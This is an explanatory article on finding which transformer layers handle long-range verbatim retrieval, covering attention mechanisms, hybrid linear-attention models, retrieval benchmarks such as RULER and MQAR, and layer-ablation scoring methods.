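# Locating long-range retrieval in the layers of a language model by ablation

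## Layers, attention and ablation

A language model can exactly copy a detail, such as a phone number or a line of code, that appeared thousands of tokens earlier in its input (a token is a word or a piece of one). This ability, called long-range verbatim retrieval, depends more on some parts of the model than on others. Researchers look for those parts by ablation, which means disabling part of a trained model, running it again and measuring what it can no longer do. Here the parts are layers, the blocks of computation that a model applies one after another to its input.

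Nearly all current language models are based on the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. Each layer has an attention sublayer followed by a feed-forward sublayer. Layer numbering starts at 0 nearest the input, so the last of 32 layers is layer 31.

### One token's way through a transformer

Suppose a long prompt contains the sentence "The door code is 4917" and ends, many pages later, with the words "The door code is". The model should now predict "4917", which for simplicity counts as one token. It first turns every token of the prompt into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in some large ones. Each position in the text has its own vector, and the layers change that vector by adding to it. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer that receives the vector x at one position computes

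h = x + Attention(x, earlier positions)

x′ = h + FeedForward(h)

and passes x′ to the next layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the sublayers so far. What a sublayer adds stays in the stream unless a later one cancels it, so layer 20 can use a result from layer 3 even if the layers in between do nothing with it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

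The attention sublayer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query q, a key k and a value v. The query encodes what kind of information is relevant at this position, the key encodes what an earlier position has to offer, and the value is the content that will travel. At position t the sublayer compares the query with the keys of all positions i up to t, turns the results into weights α, and adds up the values in those proportions:

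αₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √d)

oₜ = Σᵢ αₜᵢ vᵢ

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and both sums run over positions 1 to t. The first line is the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The exponential makes the weights very uneven. A key whose score qₜ·kᵢ / √d is 15 higher than the scores of 10,000 other keys receives 99.7% of the weight. The output is then close to a copy of that key's value, however far back it is. Softmax attention over every earlier position is called full attention.

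A sublayer runs several such computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, with queries and keys of 64 numbers each.

The feed-forward sublayer is simpler. Vaswani and colleagues apply it "to each position separately and identically", so it computes a new vector for each position from the vector at that position alone. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this limit with a model that has no layers. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", because that depends only on the present token, but it has no access to earlier tokens. In a transformer, the "4917" from many pages back can therefore reach the final position only through an attention sublayer.

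Retrieval can involve more than one attention sublayer. The query at the end of the prompt can match the position of "4917" only if the vector at that position already encodes that "the door code is" comes just before it, and an earlier layer has to add that information. Feed-forward sublayers may also help prepare the query or turn the copied value into a prediction. A model can therefore depend on many layers for a retrieval even when the decisive long-distance step happens in only one or two.

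### Cheaper forms of attention

Full attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The model also has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory while it generates text, and this key-value cache grows with every token.

Sliding-window attention limits each position to a fixed number of the most recent tokens. Vaswani and colleagues considered such a restriction and noted that, with a neighbourhood of r tokens, information takes on the order of n/r steps to cross a text of length n. With a window of 2,048 tokens, a detail 20,000 tokens back needs about ten layers to reach the end, and at each step an intermediate position has to copy it before the question about it has appeared in the text.

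Linear attention removes the cache. Instead of keeping each key and value, the layer adds them into a single matrix S, its state, and reads from that matrix later. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, write a broad class of these mechanisms as

Sₜ = Aₜ Sₜ₋₁ + kₜᵀvₜ

oₜ = qₜ Sₜ

(A final output matrix is left out here.) The product kₜᵀvₜ is a matrix that links the new key to the new value, and Aₜ controls how much of the old state is kept. The state has the same size after a million tokens as after ten. In the linear layers of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, each head has a state of 128 by 128 numbers, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. State-space models such as Mamba-2 also carry a fixed-size state through the text, and "linear attention" here includes them.

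### Why a fixed-size state loses exact details

The trouble shows when the layer reads the state back. Take the simplest case, in which nothing decays and the query equals one of the stored keys, kᵢ. The output is

(kᵢ·kᵢ) vᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (kᵢ·kⱼ) vⱼ

The first term is the value to be retrieved. The second is a mixture of all the other values, and it vanishes only if kᵢ is at right angles to every other key. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) points out that a d-dimensional space can contain only d vectors at right angles to one another. A head with 128-dimensional keys can therefore hold at most 128 associations without interference.

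Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, worked out how fast the interference grows. For random keys and values, the ratio of noise to signal after N stored pairs is about N/d, or about N / exp(2(√d − 1)) with softmax attention. For 10,000 pairs and d = 128, the ratio is about 78 by the first formula and about 1 in 100,000 by the second. Trained models do not use random keys, so these figures indicate the size of the gap but do not predict any actual model's error rate.

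A separate limit holds for any fixed-size state, however cleverly the model uses it. If there are more possible texts than possible states, some different texts must lead to the same state, and from there the model can only produce the same continuation. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) used this argument in *Repeat After Me* to prove that a model whose state holds fewer than L·log₂D − 1 bits fails to copy more than half of all random strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of D. By their estimate, 1,000 ordinary 32-bit numbers could still hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, but trained models fall far short of this bound. When the same researchers trained small models to copy strings of up to 50 letters, the accuracy of Mamba, a state-space model, dropped to zero almost as soon as the test strings were longer than that, while the accuracy of transformers declined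 much more gradually.

Newer linear layers manage their state better. Many use a delta rule, which Schlag and colleagues brought to linear attention. Before writing, the layer looks up the value that the state already returns for the new key, then stores only the difference between that value and the new one. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model with three linear layers to every full-attention layer, describes a version that also lets old content fade at a different rate in each row of the state matrix. This helps clear out stale entries but does not enlarge the matrix. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether linear models fail when they store a fact or when they read it back, since accuracy alone cannot separate the two.

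### Hybrid models

Most designers have settled on hybrid models, which keep full attention in some layers and use a mechanism that needs less computation in the others. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 has three linear layers for each full-attention layer and Granite 4.0 has nine. Raschka counts 69 linear and 24 full-attention layers in Kimi K3 (*Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). Its successor, K3.1 Pro, replaces full attention in those 24 layers with sparse attention, in which a learned component picks up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query. That limit equals the size of the sliding window above, but the chosen positions can lie anywhere in the earlier text.

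Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, trained 72 models with different linear mechanisms and different proportions of full attention. The proportion hardly affected scores on ordinary language benchmarks. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, the larger models scored between about 0.1 and 0.35 with linear layers only. Most came close to the transformer's 0.42 or passed it once a quarter of the layers had full attention. The models had at most 1.3 billion parameters and worked with texts of about 4,000 tokens, so the exact proportion may not carry over to large models.

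### Ablation and the depth profile

Layers are easy to remove because each one only adds to the residual stream. A bypass drops what a layer adds and passes its input on unchanged, and the rest of the model still runs. Milder interventions limit a layer's attention to a window or replace it with linear attention. In a restoration, researchers start from a model with linear attention in every layer and give full attention back to one layer.

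Each intervention needs a measure of what changed. For retrieval, that can be the share of hidden details that the model reproduces correctly. For prediction in general the usual measure is perplexity. If the model gives the actual next token the probability pₜ at each of T positions, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ ln pₜ)

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Because perplexity averages over all tokens, it can hide a complete loss of retrieval. Suppose one token in a thousand is a copy from far back in the text, and an ablation cuts its probability from 0.9 to 0.001. Perplexity then rises only from 10 to 10.07. Perplexity can also hide differences in retrieval between models. Jelassi and colleagues found that Mamba models had lower perplexity than Pythia transformers of similar size but were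 much worse at looking up a number in a phone book placed in the prompt.

An invented model with four layers shows how the measures work together. Intact, it retrieves 96% of hidden details and has a perplexity of 10. A researcher bypasses one layer at a time:

| Bypassed layer | Relative depth | Details retrieved | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 96% | 10.0 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 2% | 900 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 90% | 11.5 |
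| 2 | 0.67 | 11% | 10.3 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 88% | 14.0 |

The change in a measure is the layer's importance score for that measure. The retrieval scores, from input to output, are 94, 6, 85 and 8 percentage points, and this list is the model's depth profile. Layer 0 has the highest score, but the model cannot predict anything without it, so the score is little evidence about retrieval. Layer 2's score is more informative because, without that layer, the model still predicts ordinary text almost as well but loses most of its ability to copy. Relative depth, a layer's number divided by the last layer's number, allows a comparison with models that have more layers.

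Ablation gives less clear-cut results in real models. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied the 32-layer hybrid Qwen3.5-9B on a simple lookup among eight pairs of words in a short prompt. They first took the model's answer directly from a given layer, skipping all later ones. Accuracy stayed at chance until they kept layer 19, a full-attention layer at relative depth 0.61, and then jumped to two thirds of the way from chance to the intact model's level. But the lookup also failed when they kept every full-attention layer and silenced only the linear attention in layers 0 to 2. Perplexity rose from 10.6 to 1,059, so the damage was general, as with layer 0 in the table. When they silenced the linear attention in layers 16 to 18, layer 19 almost stopped attending to the right entry, but the answers stayed correct because later full-attention layers compensated. A layer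 can therefore score low because other layers can replace it, or high because the whole model depends on it.

### Why people ask where retrieval happens

Some researchers study long-range retrieval to understand how models work, and exact copying is a convenient case because the correct answer is known and appears in the prompt. Others want to build hybrid models. Training a hybrid from scratch is expensive, so many teams convert an existing transformer and must decide which of its layers keep full attention. There are more than ten million ways to choose eight layers out of 32. Kimi K3 has full attention at about every fourth layer, according to the configuration listed in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, but even spacing may not suit a transformer whose layers learned different roles before the conversion.

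Lan and colleagues measured how much the choice of layers matters by converting the same 1.7-billion-parameter transformer several times, always with the same training and with full attention in a quarter of the layers. On one of the harder tests of finding a detail in 128,000 tokens of text, the version with evenly spaced full-attention layers scored 16.4%, and the version with layers chosen for retrieval scored 94.4%. In related runs on commonsense questions, the same two ways of choosing layers gave scores within a percentage point of each other. The practical questions are therefore which layers a model needs to copy exactly from far back, as distinct from those it needs to predict text at all, and whether the answer for one model can guide the conversion of another.

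## What counts as long-range verbatim retrieval and how it is tested

A layer's importance score is a poor measure of long-range copying if the model can pass the retrieval test by guessing or by using only the last few words of the prompt. Researchers therefore look for tests that a model can pass only by reproducing something exactly from far back in the text.

### Distance and exactness

"Far back" has no fixed value in tokens. For a comparison with sliding-window attention, the natural threshold is the window width, because a single layer cannot attend to tokens beyond it. Linear attention has no such cutoff, and the difficulty of retrieval depends less on distance than on how much other material the layer has had to store in its state.

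Retrieval is exact only if the model gets every token of the detail right. A model that kept only the gist of a document might still produce a plausible door code, but not the correct one. Test designers therefore use details that are nearly impossible to guess. A model that cannot see the text has a one-in-ten-million chance of guessing a random seven-digit number.

Local processing is prediction that needs only nearby tokens. For example, a model can predict a verb form such as "eaten" or "left" from the four words "The children have already". Spelling, set phrases and most syntax also need only nearby tokens. Much of what language models do is neither local processing nor long-range verbatim retrieval. A summary of a novel depends on distant text but need not repeat any of it, and the answer to "What is the capital of Peru?" comes from training rather than the prompt.

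### Needles in haystacks

The best-known retrieval test hides one sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text, the haystack, and ends with a question about the needle. Greg Kamradt's 2023 version used a sentence about San Francisco. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a needle that is easier to vary, "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", and the model has to give the number. Its haystack consists of essays or a few sentences repeated many times. Researchers can change the length of the haystack and the depth of the needle independently, so the test is convenient for measuring the effect of distance.

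It is also easy. Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models that their developers advertised for at least 32,000 tokens, and nearly all had almost perfect scores on the plain version. Only half of them stayed above a modest threshold at 32,000 tokens on the full RULER benchmark, which adds harder tasks:

| RULER task | Shortened example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single needle | The number for *apple* is 48213. What is the number for *apple*? | 48213 |
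| Multiple keys | The number for *apple* is 48213, for *river* 90577. What is the number for *river*? | 90577 |
| Multiple values | Two numbers for *apple* stand in different places. What are they? | both numbers |
| Multiple queries | What are the numbers for *apple* and for *river*? | both numbers |
| Variable tracking | X1 = 48213, X2 = X1, X3 = X2. Which variables equal 48213? | X1, X2, X3 |
| Word counting | Which words occur most often in this long list? | the most frequent words |
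| Question answering | One of many documents contains the answer to a question. | a short phrase |

In the hardest multi-key version, the haystack consists entirely of other needles. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) criticises the plain test because a needle unrelated to the surrounding text is easier to find, an advantage that this multi-key version removes.

RULER is still in use, and *ChampionKV* (2026), which presents a method for shrinking the key-value cache, reports results on 11 of its tasks. But studies often give only a single average, which mixes retrieval with other abilities. Wang and colleagues broke it down for their 1.3-billion-parameter models. One hybrid with full attention in a quarter of its layers had nearly the same average as the transformer, but it was far better at finding single needles (0.88 against 0.56) and worse at answering questions (0.30 against 0.41).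 The word-counting scores did not follow the proportion of full attention. A layer whose ablation lowers the RULER average may therefore matter for counting or for following a chain of variables rather than for retrieval. Scores for the needle tasks alone are better evidence about copying.

### Key-value lookup and associative recall

Key-value lookup does without prose. In *Needle Threading* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2024), the prompt is a long list of paired random identifiers of 32 characters each. The model receives one identifier, the key, and has to return its partner, the value. (These keys and values are pieces of text, not the vectors inside an attention head.) With identifiers cut to four characters, an item looks like this:

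9f3a: 71c0, b28e: 04dd, 5c17: e9a2. What is the value for b28e?

The answer is 04dd, and one wrong character makes it incorrect. A model can't work it out from grammar or general knowledge. It also can't save space by summarising, because each identifier carries 128 bits, so the values in a list of 1,000 pairs carry 128,000 bits.

Roberts and colleagues tested 17 models on lists of key-value pairs that ran from 1,000 to 630,000 tokens. Most of the models became less accurate as the lists grew, especially for pairs near the middle. GPT-4o and Jamba-1.5 Large made no mistakes with single keys. Jamba is a hybrid with one full-attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, so perfect lookup does not require full attention in every layer. Roberts and colleagues also tested chains of up to 25 steps, in which the value of one pair is the key of the next. Accuracy was much lower on these, but a model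 that can copy every single value can still fail a chain by losing track of the current step.

Associative recall is the same kind of lookup in miniature. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, give the example

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2

followed by the queries A, C, F, E and B, to which the correct answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. Earlier versions had only one query per sequence, and some models without attention solved them perfectly but still recalled poorly in ordinary text. The version with several queries, called MQAR, exposes the weakness. It is small enough that researchers can train a new two-layer model for every design they want to compare.

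MQAR sequences are usually short. *Memory by Design* (2026) uses 64 to 256 tokens with at most 64 pairs, so its results concern exactness and memory capacity much more than distance. This focus on capacity also makes MQAR well suited to studying the limits of a fixed-size state. In *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) prove that the state has to grow with the input for this task. Jelassi and colleagues proved a similar limit for copying.

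### Extraction from real documents

Three other common tests use text that people wrote for other purposes. FDA contains documents about medical devices from the US Food and Drug Administration, and SWDE contains web pages. In both, the model receives a document and the name of an attribute and has to copy out the matching entry. *Just read twice* (2024) describes attributes such as a device's code, a film's director or a university's tuition fee. SQuAD pairs short passages with questions, such as "In which year did the bridge open?" after a paragraph about the bridge.

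These documents contain many similar details in natural wording, so they are more realistic than a magic number hidden among essays. They give less control over distance and guessing. For example, a model may know from training who directed a famous film. SQuAD scores usually measure how many words the answer shares with the correct one, so a partly correct answer still earns credit. The documents are also fairly short. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports contexts of under 10,000 tokens for its SWDE and RULER tests.

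### Hard cases

In an example from *Zoology*, the phrase "Hakuna Matata" occurs twice, and after the second "Hakuna" the model can copy "Matata" from ten tokens back. The copy is exact but not long-range, since a sliding window of 16 tokens would be enough. If a study counts repeated phrases in ordinary text without recording how far apart they are, a layer can score well by completing recent phrases even if it cannot retrieve a detail from 20,000 tokens back.

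Subject-verb agreement can also span a distance. In "The letters that the lawyer for the company found in the cabinet were", the verb has to agree with "letters", eleven words earlier, not with "lawyer", "company" or "cabinet". The model only needs one bit of information, that the subject is plural, and a fixed-size state can easily carry it. The model doesn't have to reproduce the word "letters". Agreement therefore counts as local processing as long as the subject is within the window. If a very long clause came in between, agreement would become a long-range task, but still not a verbatim one.

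Some questions share no words with the needle. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *NOLIMA* from such cases. In one, a character in the needle lives next to the Semper Opera, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The answer is a name that the model copies exactly from far back, so the task meets the definition. But to find the name, the model has to use the fact that the Semper Opera is in Dresden, because there is no matching word to search for. If ablating a layer lowers the score, that layer may have supplied this association or done the copying. Different attention heads may also handle literal and non-literal matches.

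*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) partly separates finding a passage from using it. It extends the *NOLIMA* texts to up to a million characters and requires the model to cite the needle as well as answer the question. A wrong answer with the right citation means the model found the passage but did not use it correctly. One variant adds a sentence that contradicts general knowledge, which should reveal whether a model relies on its training instead of the text.

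The hardest case to classify is a recall task that ends with a calculation. Li and colleagues rank layers partly by how much bypassing them harms "associative recall". In the main text they call this a synthetic key-value recall task, but according to their appendix the model has to add the values of several keys. Given A = 4, B = 3 and C = 6, the sum for A and C is 10, which does not appear in the prompt. The model has to retrieve both values correctly, but its output is not a copy of either, so a layer that does arithmetic may rank as high as one that retrieves.

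The summing task does not test verbatim retrieval alone, as defined here, and this has some effect on how the layers rank. Li and colleagues also tested plain lookup. The two tasks shared six of the nine highest-ranked layers in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 36 layers, and five of the top seven in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28. The summing task clearly measures something related to retrieval, but using it instead of plain lookup can change which layers a hybrid keeps.

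### Evidence that the two abilities come apart

In *Zoology*, Arora and colleagues separated copying from other prediction in ordinary text. They selected every token that completed a word pair from earlier in the same text, unless the pair was common in the training data. These were 6.4% of all tokens. For models with about 360 million parameters, perplexity on them was 1.98 with attention and 3.83 with Hyena, a design based on convolutions, which combine tokens at different distances with learned weights. On the remaining tokens, the two models were almost equal, at 10.62 and 10.75. Across the designs without attention, the repeated-pair tokens accounted for 82% of the average gap to the transformer. The method does not distinguish near repetitions from distant ones, so it cannot isolate long-range copying.

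Benchmarks show a similar split. Arora and colleagues (2024) compared a transformer and a Mamba model, each with about 1.3 billion parameters and trained on the same text. On commonsense questions, the transformer scored 47.6% and Mamba 46.8%, but on FDA the transformer scored 73.2% and Mamba 12.9%. The gap was smaller on SWDE (42.0% and 25.9%) and on SQuAD (36.2 and 28.2 points).

Li and colleagues varied the reach of attention more directly by converting Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct into models that use only sliding-window attention. They trained each model to imitate the original through distillation. A 16-token window was enough to recover strong commonsense scores, but RULER scores depended heavily on window width.

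Much of this result follows from the reach of the stacked windows, which is at most 576 tokens across 36 layers. That covers a commonsense question of a few dozen words, but a needle near the beginning of a 4,096-token RULER prompt is out of reach whatever the model has learned. The experiment therefore shows that commonsense benchmarks do not detect the loss of long-range attention. It is weaker evidence about local processing, because commonsense questions also draw on knowledge from training.

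In a second experiment, Li and colleagues replaced most layers of the same Qwen model and of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with linear attention and varied how many kept full attention, from one layer to all but one. Commonsense scores were close to the original with a single full-attention layer and hardly changed after that. RULER scores kept rising. With linear attention in every layer, Qwen scored 12.4% on RULER, compared with 91.7% for the original. The hybrids lay in between. The table gives their results on four retrieval tests, with the full-attention layers chosen by a form of restoration:

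| Full-attention layers (of 36) | RULER | FDA | SWDE | SQuADv2 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.2% | 60.3% | 84.0% | 9.8 |
| 9 | 86.3% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 13.4 |
| 12 | 87.3% | 78.2% | 89.3% | 13.9 |
| 18 | 90.6% | 80.0% | 89.9% | 14.0 |

The tests differ a good deal in sensitivity to the number of full-attention layers. From 5 to 18 layers, the RULER score rises by 24 points and the SWDE score by only 6, so a researcher who looked only at SWDE might conclude that five layers are nearly enough. SQuADv2, a later version of SQuAD, is hardly usable for this model. When Li and colleagues chose the layers by their importance for word counting, the SQuADv2 score fell from 13.0 with nine full-attention layers to 7.2 with 18.

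Testing with a single needle would also have hidden most of the loss. The hybrid with nine full-attention layers found the needle 99.4% of the time in 65,536 tokens, against 100% for the original. The gap became large only at 131,072 tokens, where the hybrid scored 68.4% and the original 95.4%. On the much shorter RULER prompts, the hybrid was already five points behind. Competing details and harder tasks hurt this model at much shorter lengths than distance alone did.

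These experiments show that a model can lose one ability and keep the other, but not yet that the two depend on different layers of the original transformer. Each hybrid was trained further, and its linear layers may have learned to do things the original did with full attention.

### What stands in for local processing

Most of these studies do not test local processing directly. They use perplexity or commonsense questions instead, and neither is a test of syntax. Perplexity depends on word choice, factual knowledge and copying as well as grammar. A typical commonsense question gives two ways of doing a household task, and the model is correct if it assigns the sensible one a higher probability. The model needs grammar to process the question, but it can choose wrongly because it lacks the knowledge, or correctly despite damaged grammar.

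Some of these collections are not purely local. The language average that Wang and colleagues report includes LAMBADA, in which the model needs the wider passage to predict its last word. A stable average over such tasks is good evidence that general ability has survived a change, but it can't be used to identify which layers handle agreement or word order.

Minimal pairs come closer to testing grammar alone. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "The letters in the cabinet were old" and "The letters in the cabinet was old". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. BLiMP, a widely used collection of such pairs, covers agreement and many other features of English grammar. Because the sentences are short and both versions contain nearly the same words, knowledge and long-range copying have little influence on the result.

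Neither Li and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues include a test of this kind in their comparisons. A researcher could bypass a layer and run both minimal pairs and key-value lookup to tell whether it serves retrieval or syntax. If lookup failed while agreement stayed intact, that would be much stronger evidence of a specialised layer than an unchanged commonsense score. The researcher could also test agreement across clauses of increasing length, which varies the distance without requiring an exact copy.

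## Scoring a layer by removing it

The most direct importance score compares the intact model with the same model minus one layer. If M is a measure for which higher is better, such as retrieval accuracy, the score of layer l is

s(l) = M(intact model) − M(model without layer l)

With loss, the average of −ln pₜ that appears in the exponent of perplexity, the two terms change places, so a higher score again means more damage. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, call this version Necessity:

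N(l) = Loss(model without layer l) − Loss(intact model)

This leave-one-out procedure takes 33 test runs for a model with 32 layers and needs no training.

Accuracy and loss can give the same layer quite different scores. If removing a layer lowers the probability of the correct door code from 0.99 to 0.60, the model still writes the correct code, so its accuracy does not change, but its loss on that token rises by 0.5. Accuracy also has a floor, so two layers get the same score if the model retrieves nothing without either of them, even if removing one of them also ruins all the model's other predictions. Small differences in accuracy may be due to chance, because an accuracy of 90% on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

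### What removal leaves in place

"Without layer l" can mean several things. The table lists four common interventions, where x is the vector that enters the layer:

| Intervention | What the attention sublayer adds | What the feed-forward sublayer does |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass of the whole layer | nothing | adds nothing |
| Bypass of attention only | nothing | works on x alone |
| Queries and keys set to zero | a plain average over all positions so far | works on x plus that average |
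| Mean ablation of attention | the same typical vector in every text | works on x plus that vector |

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) bypass a whole layer by setting all its weights and biases to zero, so neither sublayer adds anything to the residual stream. This also removes the feed-forward sublayer, which cannot move information between positions. A layer can therefore score high even if its attention contributes nothing to retrieval.

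To measure how much the choice of bypass matters, Abbes and colleagues ranked the layers of two models by bypassing only the attention, only the feed-forward sublayer, or the whole layer. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. The attention-only and whole-layer rankings had a correlation of 0.56 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.28 in Qwen3-8B. The attention-only and feed-forward-only rankings had a correlation of 0.43 in Llama and −0.03 in Qwen. So in Qwen3-8B, knowing which layers have important feed-forward sublayers doesn't help find the ones with important attention. Choosing which layers of a hybrid should keep full attention requires the attention-only score.

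Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, disable only the part of attention that selects positions. They set a layer's query and key matrices to zero, so that every score qₜ·kᵢ / √d is 0. Since exp(0) = 1, the softmax gives each of the t positions the same weight, and the output becomes

oₜ = (1/t) Σᵢ vᵢ

The layer still computes values and adds their average to the stream, but it can no longer pick out one of them. At position 10,000, the value of "4917" makes up 0.01% of that average. (Some models, including Qwen2.5, also add a learned constant to every query and key. Unless those constants are zero too, a fixed attention pattern remains.)

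Zhou and colleagues average the model's accuracy on FDA, SWDE and the SQuAD task of RULER, and record how far this average falls when each layer is removed. They label the quarter of layers with the largest drops as retrieval layers, and use them to choose where to repair a model that fine-tuning has made worse at retrieval.

Making a layer's attention uniform measures retrieval more closely than bypassing the whole layer, because it leaves the feed-forward sublayer and the value matrices intact. However, the score does not measure distance. A layer with purely local attention can also score high, because uniform attention prevents it from selecting even the previous word. The intervention also changes many heads that normally add almost nothing because they put most of their weight on the first token of the text, whose value is small. With uniform weights, these heads add an average of the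 values across the whole text.

### Why layer 0 comes out on top

The first layers score highest in nearly every profile of this kind. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) calls the extreme cases cornerstone layers and counts attention and feed-forward sublayers separately. In Llama 3 8B, the cornerstones are the attention sublayer of layer 0 and the feed-forward sublayers of layers 0 and 1. Removing a single cornerstone can reduce a model to random guessing. Abbes and colleagues added up the loss increases for all layers in each of ten transformers and found that layer 0 accounted for 62% of the total on average, whereas an even split in a 36-layer model would give each layer 2.8%.

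Nepal and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B could no longer write coherent text after one of their first layers was removed. Removing only the feed-forward sublayer of such a layer was enough to make the models fail completely, while removing only its attention did less harm. As with the invented four-layer model, such general damage is little evidence about retrieval.

Abbes and colleagues explain the dominance of early layers by the path that a change takes through the residual stream. Let hₗ be the stream after layer l and fₗ what the layer adds, so that hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + fₗ(hₗ₋₁). A bypass takes fₗ away. The next layer then receives a different input and adds something different, which changes the input of the layer after it, and so on to the end. For a small change, a matrix Jⱼ describes how the output of layer j responds to its input. If the last layer has the number L, the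 change that arrives there is approximately

Δh_L ≈ −(I + J_L) ⋯ (I + Jₗ₊₂)(I + Jₗ₊₁) fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

The identity matrix I represents the change itself, which the stream carries along, and each J represents one later layer's reaction to it. In a 32-layer model, a change in layer 0 passes through 31 of these factors, and a change in layer 31 passes through none. If every later layer enlarged the change by 5%, one made in layer 0 would be about 4.5 times as large by the end.

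Abbes and colleagues point out that later layers can also shrink, rotate or cancel a change, so the argument makes early dominance plausible but doesn't prove it. The formula is also an approximation for small changes, and removing layer 0 is a large change. The formal proof in their appendix assumes that layer 0 adds much more to the stream than any later layer. They support this assumption with layer 0's 62% share of the scores, which is the result that needs explaining.

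State-space models are a useful comparison because they also have a residual stream. In four Mamba models, layer 0 accounted for only 19% of the total on average, so the number of later layers cannot be the whole explanation. Abbes and colleagues suggest that Mamba depends less on its first layer because every layer reads the current token afresh through a learned gate. This explanation is doubtful because the gate's input also comes from the residual stream.

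After layer 0, Necessity rises and falls across the layers rather than declining smoothly from input to output. The six highest-scoring layers are typically 0, 1, 2, 7, 14 and 31 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 0, 6, 8, 17, 29 and 30 in Qwen3-14B. The differences among the later layers are easy to miss next to layer 0. If layer 0 takes 62% of the total in a 36-layer model, the other 35 layers average about 1% each, so it makes sense to examine them separately from layer 0.

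### How removal disturbs later layers

Leave-one-out scores may also exaggerate how much a model needs a layer, because the later layers were trained on a residual stream that always included that layer's output. For example, a layer might add 5 in a certain direction for every token, plus or minus 1 depending on the text. During training, the later layers would only have received values from 4 to 6. Bypassing the layer gives them 0, and they may produce nonsense even if the ±1 variation has nothing to do with the task.

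Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, which for a whole layer amounts to bypassing it. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) objects that zeroing an irrelevant component can push relevant ones in later layers into states that never occurred in training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds that there is no reason to regard zero as a neutral output.

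The usual alternative is mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference texts. In the example, the later layers then receive 5 and lose only the ±1. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this deletes the information that varies across the reference texts and keeps what is constant.

Two related methods avoid particular weaknesses of mean ablation. Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output from another prompt, so the inserted vector is one the model generates. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) searches for the constant that minimizes the loss, so any remaining damage cannot come from a poorly chosen constant.

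The choice between zero and mean ablation often makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled the five attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The score dropped by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, compared with about 6% for five random heads.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared setting units to zero with setting them to their average activation. It disabled the 1% of units most involved in each grammatical feature and tested the models on BLiMP, a collection of grammatical minimal pairs. The damage from the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.988 in five of the seven models, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The five models have average activations very close to zero, so the two methods insert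 nearly the same value. GPT-2's averages are often well away from zero.

Both experiments tested heads or single units. The summed output of a whole layer may have an average far from zero even if each unit's average is close to zero, so a researcher who scores layers should run both versions instead of assuming that they will agree again.

Even mean ablation does some harm wherever it is applied. In the grammar experiment, ablating the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, while ablating randomly chosen units lowered it by 5.82%. Most of the damage therefore had little to do with the selected units' role in grammar, which would not have been clear without the random control.

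Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, obtained a much clearer result for copying. Each prompt consisted of 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens again. A model that copies has a much lower loss on the second block than on the first, and Wang measured how much of that difference an ablation removed. Fixing 30 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small at their average output removed 94.7% of it. Doing the same to five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%. The copying distance was only 128 tokens, but the control shows that the effect depended on which heads were ablated, not just on how many were ablated in each layer.

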